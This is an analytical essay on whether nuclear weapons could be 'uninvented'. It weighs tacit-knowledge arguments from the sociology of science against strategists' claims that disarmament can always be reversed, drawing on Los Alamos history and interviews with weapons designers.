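# Can nuclear weapons be uninvented? Tacit knowledge, disarmament and the persistence of know-how

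## What a nuclear weapon requires and what uninventing it would mean

Nuclear weapons draw their explosive energy from the nuclei of atoms. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities the following month. Nine states now have them. Proposals to abolish them are about as old as the weapons. The standard objection is that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because the physics is in print and a disarmed state could always build it again. Since the 1990s some sociologists of science have disputed this, pointing out that building a weapon also takes practical skill. Two of these sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi, argued in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that this skill could die with the people who have it.

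### What a weapon takes

A nuclear capability rests on fissile material, published physics, practical skill, and an organisation that joins them.

Fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, sustains the explosive chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and weapons generally use a much higher proportion. Neither material occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to make it in large industrial plants or get it from someone who has. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, an essay collection whose chapter on the bomb he wrote with Spinardi, called control over these materials the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons up to that time.

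The physics that explains why a chain reaction runs and roughly how much energy it releases is, in outline, no secret. Fission weapons get their energy from splitting heavy nuclei. A gun-type weapon shoots one piece of fissile material into another, and an implosion weapon squeezes a single core until a chain reaction can run in it. A hydrogen bomb, which can be many times more powerful, uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse. A state that could not make a fission bomb therefore could not make a hydrogen bomb either, so MacKenzie narrows the question of uninvention to fission.

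Turning the physics into a weapon takes skill. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, observes that even a newcomer to bomb-building needs experienced people in older fields such as metallurgy and experimental physics. States mostly rely on their own people for this. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes often sent their first generation of scientists to foreign laboratories for training and then brought them back, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work.

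A nuclear weapon also requires organisation, which is easy to overlook. Dennis's list of requirements, which he calls incomplete, includes money, processing plants, a place to test, and institutions able to manage very large-scale construction. Maintaining finished weapons costs millions of dollars a year, perhaps billions. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie (2023) treats the weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, so for him disarming means dismantling the network as well as the warheads.

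The things a nuclear weapon requires do not all disappear in the same way. Inspectors can weigh fissile material, and a government can close a laboratory, but the physics will stay in libraries whatever anyone does. Skill is harder to assess because nobody can weigh it or look it up, and most of the argument about uninvention is over how much skill a bomb needs.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

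Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, store and copy, such as equations, drawings and computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by doing, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. In MacKenzie's account, people who never meet can share explicit knowledge through a file, but tacit knowledge has to be learned through some contact with people who have it or through a fresh round of trial and error.

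The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who had emigrated to Britain. Dennis traces it to Polanyi's politics. Polanyi feared that states, especially Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, were destroying the freedom of science, and he opposed British proposals for the government to plan research. If science depends on knowledge too personal for a state to possess, only working scientists can manage research. The same idea is now applied to nuclear weapons, which only states have ever built.

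Polanyi's standard example was riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that he knew how to ride one but could not tell how he kept his balance, and that a rider may have an entirely wrong theory of balance and still ride happily. He explained that a skilled person relies on many small acts while attending to something else. A batsman, for example, misses the ball if he looks at the bat. An instructor's words work only if the pupil finds the knack that they leave out. Polanyi extended the point beyond physical skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

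In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (1974) observed that modern physics depended on something similar in the case of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or did not.

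Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff, and only from groups that already had a working laser. He traced twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody moved to another laboratory for a longer period. He also heard of two cases in which people tried to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser, and both failed.

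The missing knowledge could be odd. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group that took this seriously could not manage it. Another group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy component on the bench, which made one wire too long for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a frame that held the component close to the electrode, and they built one too.

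How much of this knowledge could not be written down is less clear than the headline result suggests. Some of it was deliberately withheld. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done the thing but never lets anyone else do it, and competing universities answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins warned that a new experimental field probably illustrated his thesis unusually well, and he did not rule out that someone might one day build the laser using only published sources. In 1974 he thought the articles had carried almost no usable information, but in 2021 he said the journals had contained very good information. On the earlier account, the groups failed partly because nobody had told them enough. The difference between withheld knowledge and knowledge that cannot be written down matters greatly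 for weapons, because a laboratory's secret files may contain what its public papers leave out.

The laser was not an isolated case. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reported that Western scientists had only recently managed to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire made about twenty years earlier, and he attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

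### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into types in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The physician Stephen Henry clearly explains these types in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, because of how they deal with one another or what they pay attention to. Most of the trouble with the lasers seems to have been of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is tacit because of the limits of the human body. Collective tacit knowledge is judgement that people absorb from a community and that shifts with context. Henry's example is a decision chart for diagnosing a rash, which doesn't help a doctor who can't already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit,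 by explaining it or by building a machine that does the task, but that no amount of computing power would let them do the same for collective knowledge.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of the book, objects that this confuses knowledge with the task. Polanyi worked out a formula for keeping a bicycle upright. No human can use it while riding, but Collins argued that a robot with fast enough reactions might, and that bicycle riding is therefore less tacit than it looked. The critique replies that a robot's success changes nothing about how a person knows how to ride. That seems right about knowledge, but uninvention depends on whether the task can still be done, and a task that a machine can do will remain possible after the last person who could do it by hand is gone.

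The amount of tacit knowledge a technology requires can fall over time. Dennis describes the early years of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, when each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Civilian industry could presumably reduce the skill needed to make nuclear weapons, even during a period when nobody was making them.

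Bomb-making involves tacit knowledge, but how much of it a disarmed world would lose depends partly on its kind. Weapons designers could record relational knowledge before they retired, if somebody asked them the right questions. Machine tools might replace some somatic knowledge. Collective knowledge is the most likely to be lost permanently, because it would need a working community to sustain it.

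### Three meanings of "uninvent"

People who argue about whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented often mean different things by "uninvented", and evidence that settles the question for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

Taken literally, uninventing the bomb means that nobody knows how to make it any more. The test would be what is in print and how many copies exist, and a single good library would be enough to refute the claim. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the contents of physics textbooks will not vanish short of a social catastrophe, and MacKenzie judges that much of the explicit knowledge about the bomb is now irrevocably public. In this sense, people who say the bomb cannot be uninvented are right.

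In MacKenzie's weaker sense, nuclear weapons would be uninvented if so much practical skill were lost that making them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. He compares this to modern archaeologists teaching themselves to chip flint tools. They believe they have recovered a lost Stone Age skill, but they lacked sufficient instructions and cannot be sure that they work the way the original toolmakers did. This sense of uninvention already assumes that the books survive, so published physics is no evidence against it. The relevant evidence is how much time and how many failures builders with documents but no experienced colleagues needed, compared with the first builders, and how quickly skills fade after practice stops. Even reinvention would not completely repeat the 1940s because, as Dennis points out, anyone who tries now knows that a bomb is possible.

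"Uninvented" can also be a claim about time. A weapon is uninvented in this sense if rebuilding it would take longer than other states need to notice and respond:

time to rebuild > time to notice + time to respond

Suppose that rebuilding takes three years, that other states notice after six months, and that they need another year to agree on a response and carry it out. They finish with eighteen months to spare. If they notice only after two and a half years, they finish six months too late, even though the rebuilding state is no more skilled. Whether they can act in time therefore depends on how well inspectors and intelligence agencies detect secret work and what governments do once they know, as well as on how long rebuilding takes.

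Dennis's conclusion about tacit knowledge fits this last meaning best. He thinks that lacking it probably would not stop a secret programme, but would make the programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, and that the delay gives other governments time to think and act. Those governments may not use the time. US intelligence, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, knew about South Africa's small covert programme and could follow it in reasonable detail, but South Africa still built its weapons.

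A country whose weapons designers had all moved to civilian jobs and forgotten nothing could still meet the time condition if it had no fissile material and inspectors watched the plants that could make some. It could also fail the condition after losing most of its skills, if nobody was watching. Disarmament specialists tend to think in terms of a scale they call irreversibility, which is how hard, slow and costly it would be for a disarmed state to rearm.

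### Capacity and intent

All three meanings concern capacity, meaning what a state could do if it tried and how soon. Whether it would try is a separate question. Dennis begins his list of what a weapons programme needs with "in addition to the will", and MacKenzie and Spinardi, despite their interest in lost skills, call permanent disarmament ultimately a political problem.

The American programme shows how far knowledge of fission can be from a decision to build a bomb. A physicist in Washington demonstrated fission soon after news of the discovery reached the United States, but the armed services had little interest in a weapon, though the Navy thought fission might power ships. By Dennis's account, the science administrator Vannevar Bush had to set up three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences before one stated explicitly that a bomb was feasible in a reasonable time,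 and President Roosevelt gave his initial approval only in October 1941. At about the same time Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, decided against a comparable effort.

Intent can change with a government or a war scare, whereas capacity usually takes years to build up or run down, so a treaty can more easily affect capacity. The two are also hard to tell apart in the historical record, because a lack of either produces similar results. A state that never rearms may be unable to or may not want to. A programme that takes fifteen years may have lacked skilled people, or its government may have underfunded it for the first ten.

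## The case that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented

People who call the bomb permanent can accept that building one takes skill and still argue that, because people once acquired that skill from nothing, they could acquire it again. Most of them conclude that abolishing nuclear weapons would be futile or dangerous, but one of the writers who made famous the claim that the bomb is permanent wanted abolition.

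### Who has made the claim

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell traced the danger of nuclear war to what people had learned about physics, which would outlast any arsenal. A year later, in *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, six scholars writing for the general public, compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that people would have to live with the weapons.

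Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, used the claim to defend keeping nuclear weapons. In an interview published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she rejected the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's aim of a world without nuclear weapons by 2000 as neither possible nor desirable. "You cannot dis-invent the knowledge of how to make it," she said. She added that the world had no nuclear weapons on 3 September 1939, and that conventional weapons had not deterred the war. These arguments are separate, since someone could think the knowledge is permanent and still want the weapons eliminated.

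The claim returned after 2007, when four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, called for a world free of nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, later a senior Pentagon official, used the claim against the new abolition movement in 2008. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (2009) drew a different lesson from 1939 than Thatcher had. No country had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began, yet one country invented, built and used them before it ended. He saw no reason why a later war should not produce them again, since "they've already been invented".

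By 2025 hardly anyone in the field disputed that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, described it as generally understood that disarmament cannot be completely irreversible in technical terms, because nobody can erase the knowledge. Schell still accepted this in his 2009 essay *The Power of Abolition*, where he wrote that the latent nuclear capacity of nations "can never be entirely erased" but urged governments to commit themselves to abolition first and work through the obstacles afterwards. Supporters and opponents of abolition have therefore shared the premise for decades and disagreed about what follows from it.

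### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The physics that makes a nuclear explosion possible is permanent, and it is in print.
2. Everyone now knows that a nuclear weapon works.
3. A second attempt to build one would therefore be easier than the first.
4. So a disarmed state could always rearm, and disarmament can always be reversed.

Christopher Ford, a former American official for nuclear non-proliferation, argued in a December 2024 talk, *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, that people can build from scratch again what they have built from scratch once. He said it would be "vastly easier that second time" because everyone knows it is possible and many people understand the basics (Ford, 2024).

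The strongest form of the argument grants that weapons-building skill could be lost entirely. If every weapons designer died tomorrow without training a successor, a state that wanted a bomb would be roughly where the United States was in 1940. By Schelling's reckoning, the Americans took about five years from then to build two weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) describes the instruments they used for their calculations as the crudest by modern standards. Their successors would have modern computers and eighty years of published physics. On this reasoning, losing all tacit knowledge would delay a determined great power by about five years at most.

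Five years is a reasonable upper limit only for a country that could match the American wartime effort, which drew on the world's largest economy and many of its best physicists. A smaller state might need much longer, or fail. But many states could make a serious attempt. Ford cites a 1997 book whose contributors estimated that between three dozen and forty countries were technically able to build nuclear weapons, and counted 22 that possessed or controlled separated plutonium. He thinks the figures have grown since. In his 2024 talk he described nuclear latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them within a known time, as the default condition of the nuclear age.

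Disarmament can always be reversed, but the speed of reversal varies. In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, made irreversibility one of thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, called irreversibility in the strict sense "simply a fiction". A 2022 report from Wilton Park, a British conference centre, had suggested that irreversible disarmament would require the world to eliminate all fissile material and give up nuclear fission, and Ford thought even that would not be enough. He accepted that one can still ask about degrees of irreversibility, which is the question that matters for policy. Published estimates of the time a state would need to rebuild its weapons run from weeks to years, depending on what it has kept.

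### What knowing that a bomb works is worth

Why should it help to know that a task is possible, if nobody tells you how to do it?

Part of the benefit of knowing that a bomb can be built comes before the work starts. If a government thinks there is a one in five chance that a project is physically possible, it should pay for it only if success would be worth more than five times the cost. Doubt about whether a bomb was possible helped delay the American programme until late 1941. Once one country has succeeded, other governments no longer have that doubt.

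Knowing that a bomb is possible also changes what builders should conclude from a failure. Suppose that builders start with even odds that a bomb is possible, and that each serious attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success if it is. After three failures, they should see about a 25 per cent chance that a bomb is possible and about an 8 per cent chance that the next attempt will succeed. Many governments would stop there. Builders who know that a bomb is possible would blame the method, and in this simple model their next attempt would still have a 30 per cent chance of success.

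The Soviet programme shows how knowing that a bomb is feasible can change a state's priorities. Soviet spies had reported on the American project during the war, and physicists had been working on a Soviet bomb since 1943, but on a small scale. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the work under a special committee headed by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and gave it priority for the country's resources. Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked, but also that the Americans had one and would use it, so the whole change cannot be attributed to knowledge of feasibility.

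Later tests gave more countries reason to think they could build a bomb. Britain's in 1952 showed that a medium-sized power could do it, and so perhaps a country like France. China's in 1964 showed that a poor country could. Soon after the Chinese test, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, approved work on a nuclear explosive for declared peaceful purposes. But India had lost a border war to China two years earlier and had good reason to be frightened. The tests were also imperfect evidence of what a country could do alone, because British scientists had worked on the American bomb and, as Ford notes, the Soviet Union had helped China in the 1950s.

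Knowing that a bomb is possible removes doubt but supplies neither material nor skill. The laser builders Collins studied all knew that the device worked, yet none had built one from written sources alone. Knowing that a bomb works does make a second attempt easier, but how much easier depends on how much of the effort in the 1940s went into finding out whether a bomb was possible and how much went into learning to make one.

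### A race to rearm

Opponents of abolition conclude from this that a disarmed world would be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. Schelling made the best-known version of the argument, building on an article he had published in 1962.

He began by asking what it means to have the bomb. Switzerland, he said, does not really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In the same way, the useful question about a disarmed state is how many weapons it could build and how soon. He called the people, laboratories and materials it would need a mobilisation base, and thought that a world without such bases was impossible. He also did not trust inspectors to find everything. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought that the fear of a whistle-blower was the only threat to a secret store. In his view, a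 responsible government would keep some material available and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

If a major war broke out or looked likely, each government would expect its rivals to start building nuclear weapons, so each would have to start too. The first to finish might use its few weapons to destroy its enemy's laboratories and stocks, or threaten to do so unless the enemy let in inspectors to dismantle them. It might instead strike the enemy's leadership and demand surrender. Schelling noted drily that all of this would be in self-defence. He allowed that the rivals might agree to rearm together, up to small arsenals that could deter each other, but he thought this unlikely. He wrote that it would be "a nervous world", in which states kept hair-trigger plans for rebuilding and for attacking everyone else's plants.

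The danger comes from the period in which one side has weapons and the other has none:

length of monopoly = head start + (rival's rebuilding time − own rebuilding time)

If two states each need six months to rearm and one starts a month early, it has a monopoly for a month. If the late starter needs nine months, the monopoly lasts four. Both governments know that even a short monopoly might be decisive, so they have a reason to start early and to prepare in secret. Ford recounts that critics compare such arrangements to the summer of 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on striking before Russia had finished mobilising.

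The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued in 1960 that small violations of arms control agreements matter more as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden warheads change little between states that have a thousand each, but in a disarmed world they would give their owner a nuclear monopoly without any need to rebuild.

The strength of the race argument depends on how quickly disarmed states could rebuild their weapons. Schelling guessed that India, having already produced weapons, might need a few weeks or less to produce more. At that speed, almost any crisis could turn nuclear. If rebuilding took five years, most crises and many wars would end first, and only a conflict as long as the Second World War would leave time for a race. Schelling's hair triggers would therefore exist only if disarmed states kept most of their weapons complex, or at least their nuclear material and a trained staff.

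Some analysts think that even a fast race could be stable. Michael Mazarr, who edited the 1997 book, thought states were highly unlikely to adopt doctrines of firing weapons as they came off the production line. Ford doubted that a doctrine would restrain a government that saw a chance to keep its enemy disarmed. He seems to be right, particularly if the government was already losing a war.

Schelling did not think that a nervous world without nuclear weapons would be better than the present one. He pointed to more than 63 years in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war, and did not want to trade that record for a world in which former nuclear states might have to race to rearm. Schell's reply to arguments of this kind was that anyone who lists the risks of abolition should weigh them against the risks of carrying on, which include further proliferation and the annihilation of whole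 countries. Neither had a way to measure the two risks. Schelling argued that nobody had studied the dangers of a disarmed world as carefully as strategists had studied deterrence, and said he hoped the answers would be favourable.

### Weaponless deterrence

Schell had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that because nobody can erase the knowledge, disarmed states can use it to deter one another.

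The idea appeared as early as March 1946, when a committee of American officials and advisers produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report proposed that an international authority should own and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Each plant would have to stand on some country's territory, and the authority could not defend it against that country's army. The report therefore recommended spreading the plants among countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others could seize those on theirs and nobody would gain a lasting advantage. An altered version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations and failed there.

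Schell wanted a way to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, which he thought the world had no interest in doing. Under his agreement, states would destroy their weapons but stay at a defined level of readiness to build more. A state that broke the agreement and rearmed would know that its rivals would soon do the same, restoring the old balance of terror and leaving it with no advantage. Ford quotes him as saying that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Schell also wanted states to keep large, well-tested defences against missiles and bombers, which a cheating state would have to get past with a small, untested force.

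The plan had a mixed reception. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books and summed up its message as "agree to agree". A correspondent complained there that Zuckerman had ignored the central argument, that weapons could still deter without existing. The complaint was fair, but more careful critics found serious problems with the plan.

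The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that only actual weapons could deter, not the factories that make them. He argued that a state might seize some territory before its victim had rebuilt its weapons, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, identified a contradiction in Schell's proposals for weapons plants. He wanted states to disperse the plants in an emergency so that an enemy could not destroy them, but he also wanted inspectors in the plants beforehand, which would tell the enemy where they were. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed burying the facilities deep underground. Ford answered that every stage from materials store to missile would have to survive, so an enemy would need to disable only one.

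Ford raised another objection, which the literature had largely missed. Weaponless deterrence assumes that a state would break out to gain an advantage over its disarmed rivals. But a weak state that feared a neighbour's tanks might prefer a nuclear stand-off to defeat in a conventional war, in which case the threat that the neighbour would also build nuclear weapons would not deter it.

### Ford's two claims

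In 2007, as an American official, Ford said publicly that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would probably have to play a part in deterring countries from rearming in a disarmed world. Three years later, after studying the idea at length, he questioned its premise. He wrote that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence" what one used to be able to do in a field as arcane as weapons design. Yet in 2024 he said that building the weapons again would be vastly easier than building them the first time.

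The two statements are compatible because they compare relearning with different things:

time to build with a working weapons complex < time to relearn after a long gap < time to invent

If these took one month, three years and ten years, relearning would be very slow by the standards of a working weapons complex but still much quicker than invention. Also, Ford was worried in 2010 mainly about modern warheads, small enough for a missile and robust enough to survive the flight, while the 2024 claim covers any nuclear weapon. He said in the same passage that designers in the 1940s had made workable bombs with primitive tools, though these were large, inefficient and unsuited to modern delivery systems.

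The claims are harder to reconcile for modern warheads. Some experts Ford interviewed thought that a workforce that had never built or tested the existing American designs might hardly be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably. Knowing the basics is half of Ford's reason for calling the second attempt easier, but it would not help these people much, because the basics were never the hard part of such warheads. The original designers could also learn from explosive tests.

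His main evidence comes from the American weapons laboratories. The United States closed its factory for pits, the fissile cores of its warheads, in 1989, and no pit from a replacement operation passed official quality review until 2007. One expert told Ford that they had managed it after ten years, with great difficulty, and wondered whether they could after twenty or fifty. But part of the difficulty came from new safety and environmental rules, and from having to show without a nuclear test that the pits would work. A government that feared for its survival could set the rules aside and might well test. The American record therefore probably overstates how long a desperate state would need to build a weapon that merely worked. However, Ford did not quantify "vastly", and in one of the 2024 talks he described rebuilding American production capacity as "difficult, slow, and expensive".

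A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, which favours disarmament, took the 2010 paper as grounds for hope that nuclear knowledge might become too rusty to use. That goes further than the evidence supports, because Ford's examples of lost skill come from much more demanding weapons, and a crude bomb is enough to create a monopoly in a world where nobody else has one.

Both claims weaken the case for weaponless deterrence. Schell's proposal requires that states can rebuild weapons dependably and reasonably quickly, and that rivals are about equally good at it. If skills fade, written knowledge alone will not deter rivals for long. States would have to keep plants and trained people for decades without making any weapons, and governments tend to lose interest in such work. Ford thought states might need to design new warheads for easy reassembly before abolition.

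Fading skills would also widen the gap between rivals. Two states might each be able to rebuild in six months when they disarm, but forty years later one might need two years and the other five. Both would be closer to uninvention, but the more capable state could have a monopoly for three years. Ford suggests that a dictatorship could order its weapons scientists to stay, while a democracy would have to persuade good people to make a career of not building weapons. Mazarr had called such differences easy to solve, arguing that a few hundred extra weapons would not allow a disarming first strike. That may be true once both sides have arsenals, but it does not address the years when only one does.

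If rebuilding is easy, however, many more states can join the race. Brad Roberts, a contributor to Mazarr's book, warned of "wildfire" proliferation, in which each country's preparations to rebuild alarm its neighbours into making their own. Dozens of potential nuclear powers would then be competing, instead of a few former ones deterring each other. By 2024 Ford thought weaponless deterrence probably could not stabilise a world with no nuclear weapons, though he still valued the ability to rebuild in a world that had some. He argued that the United States would have cut its deployed arsenal much more slowly after the Cold War if it had not kept retired warheads in reserve as insurance.

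### Banning what nobody can forget

In a paper first published in 2008, Perkovich and Acton accepted that no human creation can be disinvented but denied that this matters. Societies have still banned and dismantled things they found too dangerous or too repugnant to keep. Nobody has disinvented the gas chambers of Nazi Germany or CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but governments prohibited CFCs and industry found substitutes. Perkovich and Acton thought that people mostly use the line about disinvention to avoid careful thinking. They saw the real issue as whether inspectors could verify that every state had dismantled its weapons, and whether other states would act against a cheat. Ward Wilson goes further and rejects the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented as a misunderstanding of how technologies end.

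Their examples show that a ban can work without anyone forgetting how to make the banned product, but they are less helpful about cheating. A factory that secretly makes CFCs earns some money and does a little damage, whereas a state with the world's only ten nuclear weapons could threaten any other country. The ban on biological weapons, which Drell and Jeanloz among others have offered as a model, is a closer match because the technology is widespread and the weapons are terrible. But Ford points out that the treaty has no system of verification and that some states secretly kept weapons programmes while belonging to it. No nuclear power would disarm on those terms. Perkovich and Acton don't propose that any should, since they expect states to keep their last weapons until they trust the enforcement.

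They also doubted that the knowledge is as durable as the slogan implies. Citing MacKenzie and Spinardi, they suggested that if tacit knowledge matters as much as the sociologists think, former nuclear states would keep their advantage only as long as their last generation of designers, engineers and process workers survived. Governments could shorten that period if they stopped recruiting some years before they disarmed. After that, a former nuclear power would find it as hard to build a bomb as any other state would, and would have to rediscover some of the skill itself.

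## The case that weapons skill dies with its holders

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the fullest argument that people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. It is the article behind Perkovich and Acton's doubts. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether someone with fissile material, the published physics and even a detailed diagram could build a bomb from those alone. If so, a good archive would preserve the ability to build a bomb indefinitely. If not, part of that ability exists only in the people who have built one, and would be lost after a long enough break.

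Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stops and no new generation learns the designers' skills, "in an important (though qualified) sense nuclear weapons will have been uninvented". They suggested that a gap of two generations might be long enough. This is uninvention in the weaker sense, in which people could make the weapons again but not simply copy them. In their newspaper article, they were bolder and called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong".

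Their evidence came from the history of wartime Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed, from interviews with later weapons designers, and from the record of how other countries got the bomb. They thought it strongly suggested a large role for tacit knowledge but did not prove one.

### A laboratory planned for 43 people

Some of the best physicists in wartime America thought that designing the bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, saying that putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems.

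That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plans for the laboratory. He allowed for 43 people: six theorists with six assistants, twelve experimenters with fourteen assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Gaps in nuclear physics explain little of this growth. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on what physicists already knew, including the basic idea of the bomb. Physicists also had a fair idea of how powerful it would be. But they had misjudged the practical work. They expected the armed services to supply a suitable gun for the gun-type weapon, but no existing gun both met their needs and fitted in an aircraft. The laboratory had to do most of the design itself, with help from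 the Navy's senior gun designer. Implosion required more precise explosives than armies or mining companies had ever wanted. In eighteen months, workers supplied more than 20,000 explosive castings for trials and rejected many more. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, because the first samples of plutonium were tiny and biologists were used to handling small specimens.

Manley had planned Los Alamos as something like a large university physics department. By 1945 it was an engineering organisation in which most people worked on one narrow task, and nobody could have known how to do the whole job.

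It is harder to say how much of the extra work depended on tacit knowledge. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that made it. The laboratory's worst crisis came in 1944, when plutonium from reactors turned out to behave differently from the earlier samples. The staff had to abandon their plan for a gun-type plutonium bomb, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. But the missing knowledge was a physical fact, which anyone could write down once somebody had measured it.

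Geoffrey Taylor's visit is better evidence. The theorists' early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical to give them much feel for what would happen. Taylor, a British scientist with immense experience of how fluids move, gave them most of the simple, intuitive ideas in conversation. The theorists were among the ablest in the world and could find the equations for fluids in textbooks, but they still needed to talk to him.

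MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the physicists might have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, which they could have looked up. The two sociologists thought the history suggested that the missing knowledge was tacit, but they called this reading tentative because the historians they relied on had not been asking about tacit knowledge. The staff of 3,000 also had to invent the bomb, so their number is a poor guide to how many people a later team would need to relearn the work.

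### What the designers said

By the 1980s weapons design had become routine, and some people in the laboratories found it dull. Designers had decades of classified records and the world's fastest computers. If tacit knowledge still mattered there, it would be hard to argue that better documents could replace it.

Between April 1989 and December 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories. Most came from Los Alamos or its rival, Lawrence Livermore in California, and two had retired from the British laboratory at Aldermaston. The interviewers had no security clearance and asked how people designed weapons rather than about the features of particular weapons. Their questions varied from person to person. They found interviewees by asking well-known staff to suggest others, so most were senior, and they did not claim that the sample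 was representative.

Designers simulate explosions with computer programs, which they call codes. A typical American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The designers trusted the basic physics behind the codes, but said that every code had to approximate that physics and that even the newest left out major pieces. One thought that the codes explained 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only half.

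Designers therefore corrected the codes against real explosions. They predicted a weapon's yield, the energy it would release, then tested the weapon and adjusted the code to match the measurement. They would not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Predictions were almost never exactly right, and people called one "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25 per cent of it.

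A code could match a test result and still be wrong. A nuclear explosion quickly destroys nearby instruments, and a weapon with instruments inside it would not work, so designers mostly measured overall results. Several accounts of what had happened inside the weapon could fit the same result. One designer explained that a model might look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, and that nobody would know in advance which circumstances those were. The laboratories devoted 10 to 30 per cent of American tests to checking their understanding of the physics rather than trying out a weapon.

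The designers said they also relied on judgement, meaning a feel for which parts of a computer code to trust and for whether age, temperature or a change in manufacture would affect a weapon. Several called their work an art. New designers with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy.

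Suppose a country has fifty weapons designers, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for thirty. About five retire every three years, so the laboratories need about seventeen trainees at any time to keep the number steady. If they stop training people, half of the designers will have retired after fifteen years and all of them after thirty. The government could still consult the retired ones for another twenty years or so. On these assumptions, a gap of two generations would be about long enough to lose everybody who had done the work.

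One designer tried to write all this judgement down in a classified textbook but gave up, explaining that the subject was "too dynamic". He may have meant that judgement cannot be put into words, which is how the story is often read, or only that weapons design changed too fast for a book to keep up. The difference matters for disarmament because, if the only obstacle was the pace of change, the book could be finished once design work stopped.

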